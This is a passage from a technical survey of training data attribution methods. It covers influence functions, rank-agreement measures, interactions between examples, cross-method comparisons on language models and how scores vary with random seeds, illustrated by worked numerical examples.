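The soft margin, in its usual form, is the log-odds m of the correct answer, and the loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss falls whenever m rises, so for any single target the two measures rank the candidates identically once the signs match. Across targets they can still disagree, as the earlier logistic regression example showed. A logit is the raw score that the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. The hard margin is the correct answer's logit minus the strongest wrong answer's logit, so it leaves out changes to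 the other wrong answers. The correct answer's logit, used alone, does not depend on any of the wrong answers' logits. If a training example raises every logit by the same amount, the correct answer's logit goes up but the loss does not change.

On FashionMNIST, removal and reweighting diverge gradually as the extra weight grows. With an extra weight of 0.00001, tau is 0.980. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, deleting one image changes its weight by 0.00005, while an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of it. The lower tau values therefore come from comparing a small change with a very large one.

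The CIFAR-10 figures for removal are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues re-optimised the network locally after each removal instead of retraining it from scratch. With an extra weight of 0.001, removal and reweighting agreed on the sign of the effect for only 5% of candidates, whereas unrelated scores would agree on about half. This may be because the extra optimisation itself changed the loss by more than any single image did. These figures are weak evidence about removal and reweighting in general.

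The largest gap on FashionMNIST is between one gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response, which approximates full re-optimisation. Such a gap can arise in a model with two parameters. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The target's gradient is (1, 0.1), example A's is (1, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). Ignoring signs, the one-step scores are 1 for A and 0.1 for B. The inverse Hessian divides each component by its curvature, which gives 1 for A and 10 for B. Re-optimisation moves the second parameter much further than one step does because the rest of the data hardly constrain it.

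Li and colleagues added a small constant to the Hessian (damping). Damping tends to make the inverse-Hessian ranking more like the one-step ranking, so it is unlikely to explain the low tau. The two rankings still share 38% of their top candidates, far more than chance, so a user who looks only at the top of each list would see much more agreement than tau suggests.

### Disagreement under the same specification

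Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed and compared an approximation with the exact effect. Agreement fell as the change to the model grew. When they increased the size of a single gradient step from 0.01 to 1, the first-order approximation ranked effects on the loss and the hard margin less accurately, but it stayed accurate for the logit, which is a linear function of this model's parameters. The inverse-Hessian score also became less accurate as they increased the extra weight from 0.00001 to 0.1.

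A larger step can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers 0.1 each. A step on example A raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.3, and a step on example B raises both by 0.2. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss is the sum of each rise multiplied by that answer's probability, which gives 0.03 for A and 0.04 for B. The exact increases are 0.034 and 0.043, so the ranking is the same. With steps ten times as large, the estimates are 0.3 and 0.4, but the exact increases are 1.07 and 0.82. A now raises the loss more than B because the wrong answer it promotes has become more likely than the correct one.

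A low rank correlation is therefore evidence of error only if both scorers estimate the same quantity. Even then, it shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Identifying which requires the exact effects under the shared specification, or a good substitute for them.

Retraining tests also measure one particular kind of effect, so a method designed to estimate the effect of one gradient step may do that well and still have a low LDS.

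The most useful specification depends on the task and the method. Li and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a larger network (ResNet-18), and used attribution scores to find the corrupted examples. They measured success by average precision, where a random ranking scores about 0.20. Switching the behaviour from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60, but lowered that of LiSSA, a way of computing influence functions, from 0.54 to 0.42. In their experiments with fine-tuned language models, the best behaviour also varied with the method and the type of planted error.

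### What additive scores leave out

A scorer can match the retraining test's specification and still do badly because it gives each training example a fixed score. Suppose examples 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and including either or both adds 6 to the output. Example 3 adds 4 and example 4 adds 1. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which is an example's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the examples. Examples 1 and 2 each contribute 6 when added before the other and 0 when added after it, so each gets 3. The four scores are 3, 3, 4 and 1.

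| Subset | Actual output | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Examples 1 and 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Examples 2 and 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Examples 1 and 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Examples 2 and 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Examples 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Examples 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.52, although the scores come from a perfect description of the outputs. No other set of fixed scores would rank all six subsets correctly. Ranking {1, 4} and {2, 4} above {1, 2} requires a higher score for example 4 than for either duplicate, and example 3 needs a higher score still. But then {3, 4} has a larger sum than {1, 2}, which is the wrong order.

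*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports the same effect in retrained models. The researchers divided the optional training data into eight groups and trained a small transformer from scratch on each of the 256 possible combinations. The task chains three additions. Each type of problem requires three relations, such as "add 4", and two interchangeable groups teach each relation. The output is the log probability of the correct final answer.

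They then fitted several predictors to the outcomes of 128 combinations and tested them on unseen combinations of four groups. One, a kernel regression, predicts a combination's outcome from those of similar combinations. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.738 with the actual outputs. The researchers next computed each group's Shapley value from the same predictor and used the sums as predictions, which gave an LDS of 0.386. A linear predictor scored 0.341 on both tests because it is already additive. The kernel regression is only slightly better than the linear predictor when judged by the LDS, but its direct correlation is more than twice as high.

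A simplified version of the task shows how low the limit can be. In this version, the output is 1 if the combination covers all three relations and 0 otherwise. A perfect predictor has a direct correlation of 1. Its Shapley values are 1/6 for each of the six relevant groups and 0 for the other two, so the sum for a combination depends only on how many relevant groups it contains. Of the 40 combinations with exactly three relevant groups, 16 have an output of 1 and 24 have an output of 0, yet all have the same sum. Across all 70 combinations of four groups, the correlation between the sums and the outputs is only 0.53.

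Interactions also occur in ordinary image data. *ProxySPEX* (2025) identifies redundant and synergistic sets of training images in CIFAR-10. The redundant images are very similar, while the synergistic ones come from different classes and together shape a decision boundary. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to the usual sum of influences. For a group of near-duplicates, the sum grows in proportion to the group's size and the pairwise terms grow faster, which corrects the double counting. On six combinations of small datasets and models, the new estimate ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than the plain sum did.

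### What ranks leave out

Neither rank correlation nor the LDS measures whether the predicted effects have the right size. If the actual effects of three removals are 2, 4 and 6 and a scorer predicts 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation and Pearson's r are both 1, even though each prediction is half the actual effect. R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the actual effects from their mean. Here it is 1 − 14/8 = −0.75, so the scorer does worse than predicting the mean effect, 4, every time.

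Rankings do not show the sign of an effect either. When removing an example was compared with giving it an extra weight of 0.00001 on FashionMNIST, tau was 0.980, but the two sets of effects had the same sign for only 78% of candidates because they changed from positive to negative at different points in the ranking. This matters to anyone who plans to delete every example with a harmful score.

Koh and colleagues explain why influence functions can rank groups well while underestimating their effects. Influence functions use the curvature of the full training loss, but removing a group also removes its share of that curvature. For a model with one parameter and a squared loss, the actual effect on a prediction is the estimated effect divided by (1 − the group's share). If every group has a share of 50%, every estimate is half the actual effect, but the ranking is correct. The ranking can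 fail when the shares differ, because a group with an estimated effect of 3 and a share of 10% has an actual effect of 3.33, while a group with an estimated effect of 2 and a share of 50% has an actual effect of 4.

Reporting an error measure alongside the rank correlation exposes such problems. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports both for summed influences. On a task that distinguishes photographs of dogs and fish, the plain sum ranked the removed groups accurately, but multiplying each group's sum by a single fitted factor raised the median R² to 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and weighting their contributions separately raised it to 0.945. These figures measure accuracy against a response found by numerical optimisation with a penalty on large changes to the model, rather than against full retraining.

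### How far the results extend to large networks

Li and colleagues could compute nearly exact rankings because their logistic regression has one best solution. A large network has many, and its developers often stop training before it reaches any of them, so re-optimising after removing an example has no single result. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the model. Tau between the loss and the hard margin was 0.747 on FashionMNIST and 0.944 on CIFAR-10, so neither figure predicts the value for a language model.

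The addition task is limited in a different way, because the researchers designed it to have strong interactions and because removing one of eight groups is a much larger change than removing one document from a large corpus. The eight-group correlations also come from a single training seed. In a less artificial test, the same researchers fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on different combinations of ten small groups of documents. A linear predictor had an R² of 0.579 on unseen combinations, and a single tensor network, which can represent interactions, had 0.668, so additive effects accounted for most of what either predictor could explain.

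## Comparing the rankings that different methods give

For a language model with billions of parameters, nobody has nearly exact effects to check a method against. Researchers can still run several methods on the same model and compare the rankings, but the result depends heavily on which part of the rankings they compare.

### Whole-list and top-of-list measures

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare whole rankings, so in a large collection they mainly reflect the order of documents with scores near zero. Someone who plans to read the ten highest-ranked documents needs a measure of agreement at the top of the ranking.

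The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the number of items that appear in the top k of both lists, divided by k. Two unrelated rankings of n items have an expected overlap of k/n. The measure ignores the order within the top k, and it treats an item that slips from rank k to rank k + 1 the same as one that falls to the bottom.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single cut-off. It is a weighted average of the overlaps at every depth:

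RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A_d,

where A_d is the top-k overlap at depth d. The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. For example, scorer P from the earlier sections ranks six training examples in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and scorer Q ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. Suppose a third scorer, R, ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5.

| Depth | Overlap of P and Q | Overlap of P and R | Weight when p = 0.5 |
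|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.031 |
| 6 and beyond | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |

Q and R each swap two pairs of neighbouring items in P, so both have a rho of 0.886 and a tau of 0.733 with P. With p = 0.5, the RBO with P is 0.48 for Q and 0.95 for R. Q's value is lower because its first item differs from P's. With p = 0.9, the values are 0.88 and 0.96, so an RBO means little unless the researcher also reports p.

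RBO also depends on the length of the lists. With p = 0.99, depths 1 to 100 carry about 63% of the weight, and two unrelated rankings have an RBO of about 0.1 if they contain 1,000 items and about 0.001 if they contain 100,000. RBO can't be negative, so it does not distinguish reversed rankings from unrelated ones as clearly as rho and tau do.

Top-of-list measures depend on very few items. When k is 10, replacing one item changes the overlap by 0.1. Two scorers' lists may also overlap because both scorers rank the same few items at the top for every target. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) selected the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images. On ArtBench-10, a collection of artworks, random selections covered 33% of the training set in total. Selections made with CLIP, a general-purpose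 image encoder, covered only 21% because they often repeated the same images. In such cases k/n, the overlap expected between random lists, is too low a baseline. A better one is the overlap between one scorer's list for a target and the other scorer's list for a different target.

### Twelve methods on fine-tuned language models

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods, which they group into four families by the information each method uses.

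| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw gradients; gradients scaled to unit length; gradients adjusted as in the Adam optimiser; gradients adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Internal states | Hidden state of the last token; average hidden state; summary of attention patterns |
| Text embeddings | Two separate embedding models |
| Shared words | BM25; TF-IDF; Jaccard similarity |

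BM25 and TF-IDF are search-engine formulas that give more weight to rare words, while Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two sets of words. Schoenegger and Roth described each document by its word similarity to the other documents, then compared these descriptions rather than using the word scores directly.

They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. This gave 35 models, all trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each model they scored 1,000 random documents and compared every pair of methods by rho, tau and RBO. They also measured representational similarity, meaning whether the same pairs of documents are similar under both methods.

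Methods from the same family had similar representations, but their rankings were less similar. Schoenegger and Roth describe rank agreement within families as moderate, though only the two embedding models' agreement stood out clearly on all three ranking measures. The gradient methods and the Hessian-adjusted method agreed more with each other than with other families, but Schoenegger and Roth call their rank agreement negligible in the discussion. Agreement across families was low, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was close to zero.

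These correlations are considerably lower than those in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which compared embedding similarity with four gradient-based methods on BERT, an early language model. According to Schoenegger and Roth, some gradient methods that need little computation correlated highly with Hessian-based ones that need much more, while similarity and gradient methods correlated only modestly. The two studies therefore order the comparisons in the same way. The models and tasks differ too much to say why the newer values are lower, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that agreement may be different for simple classification or full fine-tuning.

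The pattern of agreement changed little between base models. For each setting, a tree was built by repeatedly merging the most similar methods, and the heights at which pairs of methods joined were then correlated between settings. For trees based on rho, the average correlation between base models trained on the same task ranged from 0.74 for mathematics to 0.95 for reading comprehension. Between tasks on the same base model, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. The choice of task therefore seems to matter somewhat more than the choice of model.

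A second test, a regression fitted to the agreement values, is less informative than it looks. Dropping the base model or the dataset from the regression reduced the explained variance by only about 0.0002 or less for rho. But the regression allows a model or dataset only to raise or lower agreement for all pairs of methods together. If one pair agreed more on code and another agreed less by the same amount, the average would stay the same and the regression would miss the change.

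### Pairwise accuracy and the sign of agreement

Schoenegger and Roth add a measure they call cross-method predictability. For each target, they draw 2,000 random pairs of documents and train a classifier on 80% of them. The classifier takes as input the difference between method A's scores for the two documents and predicts which document method B ranks higher. The measure is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining pairs.

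The gradient methods predicted the Hessian-adjusted method's choices well even though their rank correlation with it was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can disagree about the full ranking and still agree strongly on pairs. They suggest this may explain why methods from different families often do similarly well in practical tests.

On a single target, however, this can't happen, because the share of pairs on which A and B agree is (1 + tau)/2. The classifier has one input and no intercept, so it can only keep A's order, with that accuracy, or reverse it, with an accuracy of (1 − tau)/2. Choosing the better direction gives

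accuracy = (1 + |tau|)/2.

The match is approximate because the classifier learns the direction from a sample of pairs and sometimes gets it wrong, and because centring the score differences shifts the decision slightly. Even so, an accuracy of 0.75 requires a |tau| of about 0.5 on a typical target.

The sign of tau affects the average tau but not the classifier's accuracy. P and Q have a tau of 0.733, so a well-trained classifier is right 87% of the time. If Q's order were exactly reversed on a second target, tau there would be −0.733 and the accuracy would still be 87%. Averaged over the two targets, tau is 0 and accuracy is 87%.

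Gradient methods could behave like this, for example in the earlier two-parameter model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, if all training gradients point in the direction (1, 0.1) and differ only in length. The table gives the scores, without minus signs, of a training example whose gradient is s times (1, 0.1).

| Target's gradient | Raw gradient score | Hessian-adjusted score | Tau between the rankings |
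|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 × s | 11 × s | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.9 × s | −9 × s | −1 |

The average tau is 0, but the classifier would be right every time on both targets. The representations match perfectly because adjusting by the inverse Hessian turns every training gradient into s times (1, 10). This toy case reproduces the three findings for the gradient methods: similar representations, high pairwise accuracy and negligible average correlation.

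A reversal on some targets is therefore a plausible explanation, but the averages do not prove it. The rankings could also be reversed on every target, since the formula for the Hessian-adjusted scores has a minus sign that the gradient formulas lack. However, with an accuracy of 0.75 or more, the average tau would then be about −0.5 or lower, which is not "negligible". Reporting the average of |tau| next to the average of tau would show whether the rankings are reversed on only some targets.

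Schoenegger and Roth's explanation is that the inverse Hessian changes the scores systematically but preserves information about which document matters more. This is compatible with the toy case, where the gradient scores contain everything needed to recover the other ranking except its direction. The missing direction is a practical problem for anyone who wants to replace a compute-heavy method with a lighter one. The classifier learned the direction separately for each target, from 1,600 pairs that the heavier method had already ranked. For every new target, a user would have to compute the heavier method's scores for at least a small sample of documents or risk getting the ranking backwards.

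They also cite a low correlation of 0.30 between the trees based on tau and those based on pairwise accuracy as evidence that the two measures capture different things. Whether it supports this depends on how consistent each measure's trees are across settings. In the same table, trees based on tau correlate with one another at 0.61 across settings, and those based on accuracy at only 0.16. Dividing 0.30 by √(0.61 × 0.16), as in the correction for attenuation, gives 0.96, which would mean that the two measures produce nearly the same trees. Elsewhere they report the stability of the accuracy trees as 0.79, which would give a corrected correlation of 0.43. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 0.30 is weak evidence that the measures differ.

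Accuracy ignores the sign, so sign changes cannot hide strong agreement between families. Among cross-family pairings, only those between word-based and embedding methods had an accuracy above 0.65. The rest were at 0.65 or below, which suggests an average |tau| of at most about 0.3. Accuracy also varied within families. For the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients, it was 0.56 on general instructions, which corresponds to a |tau| of only 0.12. It was 11 to 20 percentage points higher on the other tasks.

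### Similar performance from different rankings

Low accuracy across families weakens the suggestion that methods perform similarly in practice because they agree on pairs. Schoenegger and Roth present this explanation as a hypothesis and call for tests that compare the accuracy with results on particular tasks.

A simpler explanation is that scores on many tasks depend on only part of the ranking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain the fact that a benchmark tests. Two methods put those 50 first but order the documents within the 50 and within the other 950 in unrelated ways. Both methods get a perfect score. The rho between their rankings is only 0.14 and the tau is 0.10, since most pairs are of two irrelevant documents. The top-50 overlap is 1, and the expected top-25 overlap is 0.5.

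Performance is also far from uniform across methods. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, tests methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and the results were sensitive to how each test was designed.

Two methods can agree more on the top documents than on the full ranking. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the five nearest documents under four of their methods, choosing for each task one target with the most overlap and one with the least. In their best cases, raw gradients and one of the embedding models shared four of the five documents on code and on fact tracing, although gradient and embedding methods have almost no correlation over the full list. Raw gradients and BM25 never shared more than two. BM25 often matched prompt templates that recur throughout the data, whereas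 the gradients and embeddings tended to group examples by the behaviour they teach, such as refusing an unsafe request. These targets were hand-picked as extremes, so they show what is possible in some cases but are weak evidence about the average.

### Changing the behaviour and keeping the formula

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods that differ in the formula they use and the behaviour they trace. Ordinary influence functions trace the loss on a target. Concept Influence keeps the same inverse Hessian and training gradients, but traces how strongly the target activates a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait such as "evil". Two other methods take less compute because they use the same direction without any gradients. The vector filter measures how strongly a training example activates the direction, and projection difference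 subtracts from this the activation produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt.

These methods were tested on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. The rankings from the two gradient-based methods had correlations with each other of 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice. These correlations are modest for two methods that share a Hessian and all their training gradients. They are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the choice of behaviour alone can change how the training data is ranked.

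A method's ranking seems to depend at least as much on what it measures on the target as on whether it uses gradients. Kowal and colleagues interpret the results as two notions of influence, one for Hessian-based methods and one for methods that only compare activations, but their correlations don't fully fit this division. Concept Influence uses the Hessian, yet it is also one of the three methods that share the trait direction. Correlations among those three were almost always higher than those between the gradient-free methods and ordinary influence functions.

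### Shared words and influence

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared only the top of each ranking. They ranked 100,000 web documents by BM25 and by EK-FAC influence for each of 100 prompts, using six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The target was the prompt plus the model's own continuation. They rejected Spearman's rho because the bottom ranks dominate it and it cannot compare lists that contain different documents.

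On OLMo2-1B, BM25 and influence shared 11% of their top 100 documents, about 110 times the 0.1% expected by chance. Agreement varied widely between prompts, with an RBO close to 1 for some and close to 0 for others. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents matched closely, whereas for "If you look closely, you will notice" the two lists had nothing visible in common.

The overlap was not symmetric once the two depths differed.

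| Documents | Where they appear | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25's top 100 | Influence's top 1,000 | 34% |
| Influence's top 100 | BM25's top 1,000 | 28% |
| BM25's top 100 | Influence's top 20,000 | About 80% |
| Influence's top 100 | BM25's top 20,000 | About 65% |

By chance, the shares would be 1% for the first two rows and 20% for the last two. The same asymmetry appeared near the top of the list in all six models, though on Gemma3-1B it faded beyond about rank 5,000. This may be because documents that share rare words with a target usually affect it, while many influential documents share few words with it.

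Anders and colleagues propose making a shortlist with BM25 and refining it with influence. This would save a lot of computation, since EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs for each prompt. But the shortlist has to contain the documents that influence would rank highest, and this is the weaker direction in the table. A BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would miss 72 of influence's top 100, and one of 20,000 would still miss about 35.

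They also tested how well each method separates the other's top 100 documents from 100 random ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method scores one of the other's top documents above a random one, was 0.83 when influence scored BM25's choices and 0.63 when BM25 scored influence's choices. They describe the first result as support for the shortlist, and acknowledge that the second means BM25 may miss much of what influence finds. The first result shows that influence usually scores BM25's choices above random documents, but it doesn't measure what the shortlist left out.

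The type of influence score changed the overlap considerably. When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with plain gradient products, the top-100 overlap with BM25 fell from 11% to 1%. This is consistent with the near-zero agreement that Schoenegger and Roth found between gradients and similarity methods. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Anders and colleagues ranked by the absolute size of influence, while Schoenegger and Roth ranked by signed scores.

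### Plausible examples at the top

Agreement at the top of the ranking is not by itself evidence of faithful attribution, as Liu and colleagues point out. They compared seven attribution methods on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. All seven put skateboarding scenes at the top for a generated picture of skateboarding. But two of the methods, CLIP and DINO, are image encoders that take no account of the generator, so they would return the same images for a model trained in a completely different way. This is a reason for caution about agreement between influence and word overlap, even though the shared documents are visibly relevant.

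Their retraining test supports this. They removed the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same initial noise. They used an AUC to measure how reliably this changed the images more than removing an equal number of random training images did. An AUC of 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
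|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| TID (gradient-based) | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE (imitates TID) | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On ArtBench-10, the encoders did little better than random removal. They did much better on MS-COCO, the set of captioned photographs that the skateboarding picture comes from, and DINO came close to TIDE there. Visual similarity is therefore a fair guide to influence on MS-COCO but a poor one on ArtBench-10, and looking at the top few images would not have shown this difference.

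TIDE is a small network that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's internal activations. Over the full training sets, the two methods' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.87 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 on ArtBench-10 and 0.86 on MS-COCO, far higher than the correlations between unrelated methods in the language-model studies. Even so, TIDE's AUC was 0.039 lower than TID's on ArtBench-10, where their rankings agreed most, and 0.023 higher on CIFAR-10.

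## Running the same scorer again with new random seeds

A low correlation between two scorers may mean that the methods disagree, or that one method's scores change greatly with the random seed. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained the same small network from different random initialisations and computed influence functions on each copy. The scores from two copies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.023. By the attenuation formula, even a noise-free scorer with the same expected scores would correlate with one of these runs at only √0.023, or 0.15. An observed correlation of 0.1 with some other method would therefore be almost no evidence either way. If the two scorers had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, the ceiling on their correlation would be 0.82, and a correlation of 0.1 would be clear evidence of disagreement.

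### Measuring each source of variation

To measure reliability, a researcher trains the model several times, computes a table of scores from each run, correlates each target's rows between every pair of runs, and averages the correlations. Four runs give six pairs, but the pairs reuse the same four models, so the average is less certain than one from six independent pairs.

The result depends on what changes between runs. Changing the initialisation (the random starting values of the parameters) or the data order requires a new training run. A researcher can vary other sources of randomness on a single trained model with little extra compute, including the choice of saved checkpoint, TRAK's random projection and the random sampling in EK-FAC. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, repeated an EK-FAC computation on a language model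 with identical settings and sometimes got different results. They think the probable cause is the sampled model answers that EK-FAC uses to approximate the Hessian.

Suppose the signal accounts for 60% of the variance in a scorer's scores, initialisation for 30% and data order for 10%, with no interaction between them.

| What changes between runs | What the runs share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
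| Data order | Signal and initialisation | 0.90 |
| Initialisation | Signal and data order | 0.70 |
| Both | Signal | 0.60 |

Someone who varied only the data order would report 0.90, but a colleague who trained the model from scratch would get only 0.60. All three figures come from runs with a fixed training set, so they leave out the variation from resampling the data.

A random projection can introduce systematic error as well as noise. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that when TRAK compresses gradients from d dimensions to k, it shrinks a training example's influence on itself more than its influence on an unrelated target. To distinguish the two, k has to be much larger than d/‖β*‖², where β* is the vector of true coefficients in the model being analysed. For example, if d is one million and ‖β*‖² is 1,000, k has to be much larger than 1,000.

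### Two early studies of instability

K and Søgaard used 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones from the standard MNIST dataset, and about 800 images of the letters A and B from a similar dataset, CoMNIST. For each of 200 test images, they compared scores across four seeds, changing only the initialisation, only the data order or only the batch size. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the scores on MNIST, along with the share of the top 10% of training images that two initialisations had in common, which would be about 10% for unrelated rankings.

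| Scorer | New initialisation | New data order | New batch size | Top-10% overlap, new initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 26% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.574 | 0.354 | not tested | 55% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 56% |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 | 59% |
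| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 55% |

Representer point selection scores a training example by the similarity of its last-hidden-layer activations to the target's, multiplied by the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's output.

In K and Søgaard's results, leave-one-out and influence-function scores hardly repeat at all with new seeds, while most of the other methods' scores repeat fairly well. They nevertheless call all these methods extremely sensitive to randomness. The leave-one-out result matters most because many earlier studies used leave-one-out as the ground truth. Numerical problems may partly explain the influence-function result. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, which is singular for such networks, and small changes to the damping changed the scores a lot. The result therefore does not show that EK-FAC is equally unstable.

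Step-by-step TracIn is the only method in the table that was clearly more sensitive to data order than to initialisation. An example seen early, when there is more loss to remove, can get more credit than a near-copy seen later.

The top of a ranking can also be unstable even when the correlation is high. On CoMNIST, Grad-Cos had a Pearson correlation of 0.963 across initialisations, but its top-10% overlap was only 35%. The two classes probably explain this. Suppose every training image of the target's class scores about 1, every image of the other class scores about −1, and images within a class differ only by noise that is independent between runs and has a standard deviation of 0.2. Pearson's r between two runs would be 1/1.04, or 0.96, and Spearman's rho would be about 0.75. Each run's top 10% would be a random fifth of the target's class, so the overlap would be about 20%. The actual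 rho was 0.824, so Grad-Cos seems to repeat some of the order within classes, but much of its 0.963 Pearson correlation may only reflect the class labels.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar gap when the sample of evaluation prompts changes instead of the model. The researchers estimated weights for 75 features from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weights had cosine similarities of about 0.8 between samples, but the lists of the top five features from any two samples shared two to four entries.

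Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked whether each training example's effect could be distinguished from noise. They used 150 training and 900 test images from three MNIST classes, and 500 of each from CIFAR-10. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average effect across the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs differed from zero. These are the average p-values, where a higher value means that noise is more dominant.

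| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, three classes | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initialisation is the larger source of variation. Most of K and Søgaard's correlations support this conclusion. But the low p-values for batch order on MNIST do not show that the effects would persist under a new initialisation, because all ten runs started from the same one.

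The p-values are more useful for comparing rows than as literal probabilities. Some of the averages are above 0.5, which is what a well-calibrated test would give if no training image had any effect. One possible reason is that the models trained with and without an image shared their initialisations. Much of the variation between initialisations then cancels in the average effect, but the test still counts it as noise. The test also treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints as independent, although they come from only ten runs per training set, which makes the p-values too low.

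Leave-one-out effects were noisier in larger models. When only the batch order varied, the average leave-one-out p-value on MNIST rose from 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. Starting from a pretrained model therefore did not stabilize the effects of single images. But some pairs of training and test images had low noise in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

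### Averaging over 20 models

K and Søgaard addressed this by averaging the scores over many training runs. They trained two separate sets of 20 models, varying initialisation and data order, and correlated the two sets' average scores. The last column gives the result of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to their single-run correlations on MNIST.

| Scorer | Single runs | Averages of 20 runs | Predicted for 20 runs |
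|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.862 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.139 |
| TracIn, every step | 0.411 | 0.667 | 0.933 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.988 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.984 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Averaging helped every method except influence functions, but several gained less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every run is equally noisy. If a few runs have much larger gradients than the rest, their scores dominate the average, and averaging 20 runs reduces the noise less than expected. This would explain why the gain for Grad-Cos, which divides out the lengths of the gradients, matches the formula's prediction. Rescaling each run's scores before averaging would be a simple test of this explanation.

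The estimates are also rough. Leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.238 when both initialisation and data order changed, but at 0.043 and 0.112 when just one changed. Changing more should not increase agreement, so these differences are probably due to the small number of models and a few extreme scores.

### Putting the randomness into the definition

An average over seeds is the right target only when the goal is to predict what a newly trained model would do. *MAGIC* (2025) fixes all the randomness and estimates how one specific model would have changed with different data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. It finds training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean, which an average over seeds would miss.

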